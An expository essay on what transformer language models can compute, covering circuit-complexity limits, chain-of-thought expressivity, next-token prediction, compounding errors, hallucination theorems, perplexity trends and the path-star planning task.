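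Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and "log precision" can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass. Log precision means that the number of bits in each intermediate value grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n. This is a mild assumption, since 20 bits are enough to number every position in a text of a million tokens. The proof replaces each layer with a constant-depth circuit. Attention is the hardest part to replace because it averages up to n vectors, but threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth doesn't depend on n either. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so more exact arithmetic would not remove the limit.

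Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the weakness to the parallel processing that makes transformers practical to train at scale. A computation that parallel cannot carry out long chains of dependent steps. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits, and call this a potential weakness of scaling itself. A larger model usually has more layers, but that number is still fixed before the model receives a prompt.

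### Tracking five cups

The standard example is a shell game with five cups, labeled A to E and placed in a row. The task is to give their final order after a long list of swaps, such as "positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3". Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because the order of the swaps affects the result. Starting from ABCDE, the two swaps above give BCADE, but in the reverse order they give CABDE.

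Mathematicians call this the word problem for S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. It belongs to the class NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of n. A circuit can solve it by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, each pair becoming a single rearrangement, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. This takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024 swaps and eleven for a list twice as long, whereas a TC⁰ circuit has the same number of rounds for every length.

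Most theorists doubt that a cleverer method could solve the problem with constant depth, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, explains why. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the five-object problem is complete for NC¹, meaning that a very simple circuit can translate any other problem in the class into it. A constant-depth solution for five cups would therefore solve everything in NC¹, making the two classes the same. If they differ, no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can track five cups through lists of every length in a single forward pass.

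*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that researchers don't know whether TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. No one has ruled out that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve every problem in P, although hardly anyone believes they can.

The difficulty also depends on the number of cups. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which threshold gates can compute. With three or four, the order of the swaps matters, but the rearrangements form a solvable group, so a circuit can break the problem into a fixed number of simpler stages that mostly involve counting. This approach first fails at five cups.

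This theorem does not explain some failures that seem to fit it. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved that following five or more identical objects in a video is NC¹-complete, and then tested models on short videos with three cups or cards and five swaps. Gemini-3-Pro scored 34 per cent, where guessing would give 33. Three objects and five swaps are far too few for an asymptotic limit to matter, and the models did no better with two objects. The stronger reasoning models wrote out a sequence of swaps and reasoned soundly from it, but they had misread the video and listed swaps that never happened. After Liu and Lee trained a smaller model to write out the objects' paths correctly, its accuracy rose above 90 per cent.

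### Writing the arrangement down

Now let the model write the arrangement after every swap:

| Swap read | Arrangement written |
|---|---|
| start | ABCDE |
| 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 and 4 | BCDAE |
| 1 and 2 | CBDAE |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap, so each forward pass performs the same small step however long the list is. The result from the last layer returns to the first layer as a token, and this loop provides the depth that the network lacks. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that a transformer with one or two layers can compose the elements of any such group in this way.

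He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on small transformers with a close relative of the cup problem, which uses only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. Four-layer models that wrote down each intermediate result got every answer right up to the longest input, 128 rearrangements. Replacing the written steps with filler before the model answered cut accuracy to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing (1.7 per cent). Models without written steps could follow only the beginning of the list, about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. As the theory predicts, models with more layers could follow longer lists but still had a limit.

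He and colleagues also prove that, on problems like this, nothing that a constant number of passes could produce can replace the chain. Filler tokens do not help, because they make the computation wider but not deeper. A method that compresses the chain into a few tokens must lose accuracy once the input is long enough. These conclusions hold however the model was trained, but for the cup problem they also depend on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve it.

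### How much power each amount of writing adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. In their central construction, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape while moving one cell at a time. The text serves as the machine's memory, with one token for each step that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position. It then uses attention to find the last time the machine was at that position and reads off the symbol it wrote there.

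| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Steps if n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | 0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still at most TC⁰ | about 10 |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | about 1,000 |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links | about 1 million |
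| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | about 1 billion for n³ |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, such as the 120 arrangements of five cups, and moves between them as it reads the input. The row for logarithmic steps follows Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, which gives a tighter bound than Merrill and Sabharwal's original. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

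The last row matters most for the argument about AGI. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others. The proof uses idealised attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest, and makes small changes to masking and normalisation. Real models use softmax attention, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that softmax transformers with log precision can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain of written steps can be as long as needed.

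No fixed budget of steps is enough for everything in P. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve in a number of steps proportional to r(n). Some problems are therefore solvable in about n^1.01 steps but not in about n. Earlier simulations had implied only that raising the budget to its ninth power adds something. Le and colleagues sharpened this by padding the inputs with dummy symbols, a classical technique that they adapted to transformers. Unlike the negative result about the cups, their theorem does not depend on an unproven conjecture, because it rests on a theorem from the 1960s about Turing machines.

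Each step in a chain of thought requires a full forward pass, and the total work of attention grows with the square of the chain's length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of n steps is routine; it has the same length as the reasoning in the earlier calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A chain of n² steps takes at least a thousand times as much computation and would by itself fill a context window of a million tokens. A chain of n³ steps would need a window a thousand times larger than that. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that running a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably intractable in practice. A conventional program could do the same calculation with a tiny fraction of the computation, which is a good reason for a harness to let the model run code.

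### How simple the predictor can be

Much of this power comes from the loop and very little from the transformer. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, considered a linear predictor, which multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, in a single step, but it can with one intermediate token. The predictor first writes a token c, which is 1 if a + b ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise, and then answers 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1. If both bits are 1, c is 1 and the final sum is 0, so the predictor correctly answers 0.

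Malach generalised this to any function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently. A linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate each such function from a suitable set of training texts, whose length grows only polynomially with the machine's running time. Malach also trained a simple network without attention on worked examples of four-digit multiplication. It got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3 per cent for the GPT-4 of 2023. Because this network could do only this task and GPT-4 was a general model, the comparison mostly shows how much worked steps help.

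The theorem makes two strong assumptions: the model can use a different set of weights at each position in the chain, unlike a real language model, and the training texts spell out the intermediate steps of the target computation. Malach correctly notes that if some computer program could achieve AGI, then a simple next-token predictor could in theory achieve it too, given suitable data. But the data in the proof are records of the program's own internal steps, so anyone able to produce them would already have the program. Human writing contains some of the steps by which people reach conclusions, but nobody knows whether it contains enough of them.

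The October 2026 paper by Magen and colleagues drops the assumption about separate weights. Its predictor is a single artificial neuron, which computes one weighted sum followed by a simple function such as a threshold, using the same weights at every step. The paper proves that this neuron can simulate any circuit with s gates of the same type and n inputs. The number of weights needed is proportional to ns + s² and the number of steps to s², regardless of the circuit's depth. Since circuits of polynomial size can simulate polynomial-time Turing machines, the neuron can too.

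The difficulty is that each weight in such a neuron applies at a fixed distance, one to the previous token, another to the token before that, and so on. If the neuron computed the circuit's gates at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, the wires from gate 1 to gate 2 and from gate 2 to gate 3 would both span a distance of 1 and would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues instead spread the gates out over steps such as 1, 2, 5 and 7, which mathematicians call a Sidon set. Every pair of these steps is a different distance apart (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6), so each wire gets its own weight. The construction still needs a fixed preliminary step that rearranges and pads the input, and a separate neuron for each circuit. It doesn't show that replacing a language model with one neuron would be practical.

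### Expressing a computation and learning it

The results so far mostly concern expressivity, meaning whether some setting of the weights would carry out a given computation. Training might never find that setting. Magen and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can learn the neuron if the training data include the complete chain of intermediate values. No polynomial-time algorithm can do so in general from questions and final answers alone, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them.

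Malach gives a more concrete example, which is learning to tell whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of n bits is odd or even. In some settings, gradient-based training on answers alone needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to find the subset, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. If the training data includes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n, even a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently.

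Experiments by He and colleagues show the same gap in trained transformers. One of their tasks used another group of 60 elements for which a constant-depth circuit is known to exist, yet models trained without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right on inputs of length 128. Larger models can fail even with a chain of thought. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from 2025, had to follow an object through a series of rotations described in words, with every possible transition listed in the prompt. Using its full chain of thought, it was right 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. The theorems guarantee only that some transformer can do this task perfectly.

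Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. The hardness result doesn't rule out learning to reason this way, because it is about the worst case. A pretrained model has already seen many worked solutions, and easy problems can prepare it for hard ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) reaches a positive result for this kind of training.

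### Where the limit applies

The TC⁰ theorem limits what a transformer can compute in one step, so it applies to an answer the model gives immediately and to the choice of each token. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in their 2022 paper that a model which conditions on its own earlier output, as every chatbot does, falls outside their setup. Critics who cite the theorem against language models in general therefore misapply it. The limit also holds for recurrent depth if the number of repetitions is fixed, but repetitions that increased with the length of the problem would escape it, as written steps do. If, as Pachocki says, the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, each of its tokens is still the product of a shallow computation. People also follow the cups in a shell game one swap at a time, so the fair comparison is with the model's whole generating process.

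Strictly speaking, real language models are not Turing-complete, meaning that they cannot simulate every Turing machine. The proofs of Turing completeness assume a chain of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with it, whereas a real model has a finite context window and stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits. This does not show that language models are incapable of general computation, since a laptop also has finite memory and is still considered a general-purpose computer. The restriction to P is equally harmless. Many scheduling and planning problems probably lie outside P, but if they do, no efficient program can solve every case of them, and there is no reason to think people can.

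The theorems therefore refute one version of the architectural claim, that a system with fixed computation per token cannot do more computation on harder problems, since it can do so by writing more tokens. They barely affect the complaint about frozen weights. A transformer with a chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, so it could in principle run a learning algorithm inside its context window, but this would not change its weights.

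## What follows from predicting one token at a time

People often object that a language model writes blindly, because it fixes each token before it has written the rest. Probability theory doesn't support the objection in this form. By the chain rule, any distribution over texts is equal to a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A machine with exactly the right next-token probabilities would write as well as whoever wrote the original texts, whether those were shopping lists or a perfect mathematician's proofs.

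The right probabilities also depend on what comes later. Suppose a text begins "For lunch she ate", and the writer would name an apple next seven times in ten and a pear otherwise. The correct probability of "an" as the next word is then 0.7, because "an" comes before "apple" but not "pear". In general, a token's probability is the total probability of all texts that continue with it, divided by the total for all texts that share the same beginning. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³ ways to write the next ten. No model can add up the probabilities of these one by one, so a real model has to approximate.

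Cao and Vempala show how hard the approximation can be with a prompt that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that composed the whole sentence at once could pick some primes, multiply them and write the sentence. A next-token predictor gets the product first and has to factor it, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two large random primes. If the text gave the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply them. Writing from left to right can therefore turn an easy problem into a hard one, though a person given the same number would face the same difficulty.

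LeCun objects to predicting one token at a time mainly for data other than text. In a debate with the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he argued that a dictionary is finite but the list of things that may happen next in a video is practically infinite. A digital video is also a finite string of symbols, so the chain rule still applies to it. LeCun's objection is practical. He argues that two decades of attempts to predict pixels have not produced an understanding of physics.

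### Prediction as understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued in 2023 interviews that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding whatever produced the text. His example was a detective novel whose last page reads "the murderer is", followed by a name. Word frequencies give little help in predicting the name, but a reader who has followed the clues can do it. Sutskever argued that a model that predicts the name reliably must have followed the clues too. He also thought that such a model might go beyond its training data by working out what a person wiser than anyone who wrote that data would write.

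Much depends on the words "well enough". Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and six suspects. A model that guesses among the suspects at random has a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79, on the name. Solving the crime would lower its average loss per token over the whole book by only 0.00002. Training does favour the solution, and it gives that token the same weight as any other, but few tokens require detective work and a great many are routine, such as commas. A model can also get the name right because its training data included a review that gives the ending away.

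In reply to such doubts, Brown said that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. That is better evidence than the detective story, which shows that understanding would lower the loss, but not that training will produce understanding or that there is no easier way to lower the loss.

### A theorem about longer passages

Cao and Vempala's main theorem makes precise the idea that a model good at predicting the next token is also good at more than that. It uses distinguishers, which are yes-or-no tests applied to the text so far and the next k tokens. One distinguisher might flag bad grammar and another incorrect sums. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones. If a test finds arithmetic errors in 3 per cent of the model's continuations and in 1 per cent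 of the real ones, its advantage is 0.02.

The theorem is about recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a fixed-size memory forward. It states that, at a suitable network size, minimising next-token loss alone produces a model that no distinguisher up to a given size has an advantage greater than ε against.

The proof starts by supposing that a test with advantage α exists. Making every continuation that the test flags less likely would then lower the model's loss by at least α²/4k. The improved network would be only slightly larger, since it needs little more than the old network and the test. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by ε²/4k, no test has an advantage above ε, and this holds even if nobody knows what the tests are. The loss can fall by that amount only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, so most network sizes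 in a large enough range meet the condition that a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss that much.

The required size grows with k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest distinguisher, and does not depend on the length of the document. But the condition on the loss is strict, since ε²/4k is 0.000025 for passages of 100 tokens (k = 100) and an advantage of 0.1 (ε = 0.1).

The theorem has several limits when applied to a working language model. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, but gradient descent may not find it. The network's running time can grow exponentially with k, and Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts, such as those with prime factors. The model also comes to resemble its training data, including any mistakes.

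The guarantee is also limited for long answers, because in the definition of advantage each k-token continuation follows a real document. It covers the first k tokens the model writes after that document, but it does not directly cover a passage that follows thousands of the model's own tokens, some of which may be wrong.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is about exactly this situation. He presented it in March 2023, at a debate at New York University, on a slide that called autoregressive models "doomed". Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, reproduces the posts in which he explained it. Let e be the probability that a generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. Then

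probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate e | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

LeCun concedes that training can make e smaller, but he argues that it cannot eliminate the problem and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this view in September 2025.

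Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda (2026) asks in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* whether real systems' errors are independent and cannot be corrected, as the formula assumes. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The argument depends on what counts as an error. If e is the rate of wrong tokens, the formula fails whenever a model can notice a mistake and correct it. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant makes this point about models that reason in text, which can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1 per cent of tokens, then has a 10 per cent chance of getting back on track at each later token. As the text grows, the chance that the model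 is on track levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent. Without repairs, that chance falls to 0.004 per cent after 1,000 tokens.

On a stricter reading, only a fatal error counts as "leaving the tree". The formula is then nearly true by definition, but e is no longer the rate of visible mistakes and may be very small. It can also vary between tokens, since most tokens in an answer are close to certain or have harmless alternatives. If only ten tokens in a thousand can ruin the answer, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the answer avoids a fatal error about 90 per cent of the time. The success rate approaches zero only if new risks of fatal error keep appearing as the text grows. That may well happen with an agent that sends emails and deletes files, because it cannot undo all of its actions.

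### What happens on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn LeCun's formula round. If every step succeeds with probability p and no error can be repaired, the longest task a model completes with probability s has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For a success rate of one half, 99 per cent accuracy per step gives 69 steps, 99.9 per cent gives 693 and 99.99 per cent gives 6,931. The last improvement would hardly register on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The same compounding that dooms a mediocre model greatly rewards a small gain in a good one.

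Sinha and colleagues then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

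To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly after a clean history but still did worse after one with errors. Errors are therefore not independent, and for these models the dependence lowers accuracy more than LeCun's formula implies. Sinha and colleagues link the effect to the training objective, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

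Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue the text in the same vein. A more mundane possible explanation is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh. Removing old turns also helped the models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

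In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn, with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. Adding a list is an easy long task, because a machine can add parts of it in parallel. Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

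The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for more realistic work in a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* The testing organisation METR had graded software tasks by how long they take a person, and Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results fairly well. Under this model, an agent has a half-life h and completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). If h is one hour, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. LeCun's curve has the same shape, with length measured in tokens instead of minutes. Ord's result supports that shape, but h is not a fixed property of autoregressive models and has grown quickly from one generation to the next.

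*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the word "doomed". It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models had succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

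Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Every call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software collected answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, a model with accuracy p settles on the right move with probability

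1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, its chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly without voting is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Accepting a move only once it leads by two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The team required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

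Voting works only if separate attempts seldom make the same mistake. If a model had a fixed misconception, the wrong answer would win every time. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs had no errors in common. In the full run, the first two votes were wrong on more moves than expected, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, apparently because the reasoning had become confused, so the software threw out overlong and badly formatted answers.

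The experiment did not test planning, since people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. The result also depended heavily on the harness. But the model was an ordinary autoregressive one, which is enough to refute the claim that only a different kind of model could stop errors from compounding. Voting on larger pieces would have worked less well, because long answers rarely match exactly and the computation needed therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. That may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on whole answers.

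### Why models state falsehoods

Hallucinations are false statements that a model produces as if they were fact. The main theorems about them do not depend on output length, compounding errors or writing token by token. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derive these theorems from statistics alone, so the results would also hold for a system that produced whole paragraphs at once.

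The 2025 paper compares writing with an easier job, telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz by answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

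generation error ≥ 2 × quiz error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Take a question about someone's birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model gets 10 per cent of the quiz wrong and is well calibrated, it must give a wrong date at least 19.7 per cent of the time.

A model can fail the quiz by giving an error too much probability, in which case it will sometimes write that error. It can also fail by giving a valid statement too little probability. The missing probability then goes mostly to errors, because they far outnumber valid statements. Pretraining keeps the miscalibration δ small, because a model could lower its loss by correcting it.

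Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them does not help a model with the next. For such facts, the theorems show that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If one birthday fact in five appears only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no mistakes. Facts seen once matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing from the data, an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s. Similarly, someone who keeps meeting new species on every walk has probably not yet seen most of the species in the forest.

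Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know". A program that looks up answers in a database and declines to answer when it finds none never hallucinates, but it is not a well-fitted model of its training text. The theorems therefore apply to pretrained models, and post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than not answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.75, the penalty is three points, and a guess with probability q of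 being right has an expected score of q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.75.

OpenAI's results from 2025 show how much abstention can reduce wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini would come out slightly ahead, although it hallucinated nearly three times as often. Both models are now old, and the hallucination rates would be much lower on everyday questions. Still, the rates differed this much between two models with about the same knowledge, so a large part of the hallucination rate cannot be due to next-token prediction as such.

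### Falling prediction error

If prediction brings understanding, models that predict better should also be more capable. For years outsiders had little data on this for the leading models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki disclosed the prediction error of the company's pretrained models on its internal code. Their log-perplexity, or average loss per token, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model.

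The differences are small per token, but they also compound. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4 gave the actual next token a probability of about 40 per cent (as a geometric mean) and the recent model gave it about 47 per cent. By the chain rule, a typical passage of 100 tokens is about three million times as probable under the recent model as under GPT-4.

Pachocki attributes most of the progress in ability to this fall. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently, GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, and the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be, which limits the measure's use for prediction. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the correlation but asks how much of it exists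 only because everything about the models has been improving at once.

The series contains a long exception. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and a steep fall only from GPT-5.3 onwards. Models still improved in between. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-4 led a combined index of benchmark results for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later leader has held the top place for more than a little over three months. Much of OpenAI's progress in those years apparently came from reinforcement learning and written reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

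Part of the flat stretch may also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and if the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some real improvement. Ord suspects that the measurement explains the shape of the graph, though thezvi doubts it. Comparisons between companies are harder still. Microsoft could report 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on the same scale only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to the test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte of text in future, so that the choice of tokenizer would not affect the comparison.

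A low score also does not prove that a model is accurate, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. No one knows how far the loss can fall. It is the sum of the text's own unpredictability, which sets a floor, and the model's distance from the true distribution, which can shrink. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten near the floor while each small reduction in loss brings a larger gain in ability, so a slowdown in the loss would not by itself show that progress had stopped.

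## Experiments on planning, probability and reasoning

A model can have a low average loss and still fail completely at the one token on which an answer depends. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task that consistently produces this failure. The models they trained predicted almost every token of the answer perfectly but did no better than guessing on the task itself.

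### A graph with one decision

The path-star task uses a graph, which is a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way links. Several arms lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a named goal. A small case with two arms would be

12 → 31 → 7 → 45

12 → 8 → 26 → 90

The model gets the links in random order, for example 7→45, 12→8, 26→90, 12→31, 8→26, 31→7, followed by the start (12) and the goal (45). The right answer is 12, 31, 7, 45. A person would probably work backwards from 45 to 7 to 31, which is linked to the start. The only decision is whether to begin with 31 or 8, since every later node has at most one link leading out.

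Under teacher forcing, the model is given 31 before it must predict 7, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every node after the first decision, so those nodes soon stop contributing to the loss. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the model must then learn the first step without any training signal from the later ones.

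That step is hard to learn on its own. The network has to chain one backward lookup for each link in the arm, and a single wrong lookup leads to an unrelated node. A nearly correct procedure therefore does no better than a bad one, and gradient descent gets no signal for improving it. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions about the learner, the search takes time exponential in the number of steps.

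The researchers trained their models on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape with different node numbers. The models were a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a recurrent network that does not use attention. All scored about 1/d on graphs with d arms, or 50 per cent with two arms and 20 per cent with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm correctly to its end, even if it was the wrong arm, so they had learned to follow arms but not to choose the right one.

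This problem differs from the compounding errors LeCun describes, because the model never learned in training how to make the first decision, and so gets it wrong.

Two controls support the diagnosis. In one, the models learned to write the arm from the goal back to the start. Each step is then a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The other control, teacherless training, replaced the correct answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so that the model had to work out every node from the graph alone. The models usually could not fit even the training data this way, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new cases. They learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect from a model working backwards.

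### How small changes remove the failure

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the result, then varied the task to test whether the failure comes from teacher forcing itself or from the way the task presents the graph. Models trained to output only the first step failed in all 11 runs at every number of arms tested. The shortcut therefore does harm only indirectly, by removing the rest of the answer as a source of training signal.

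Models succeeded in every run with two to five arms when the links of each arm were kept together and in order and the question came before the graph. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in that format a model can find the first step by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Frydenlund also proved that some decoder-only transformer can solve the version with shuffled links, so the difficulty is in learning the computation.

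In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several ways to teach the shuffled version to small decoder-only models with ordinary teacher forcing. The simplest was to name a random node on the arm as the goal during training, instead of always the last one. If the goal is one link from the start, the first step is obvious, if it is two links away, one backward lookup is enough, and so on up to the full length of the arm. Mixing graphs of different sizes also worked, as did hiding part of the correct answer during training. Frydenlund argues that all these methods supply easier versions of the problem that build up to the hard one. Several of them leave the shortcut available, so blocking it isn't necessary.

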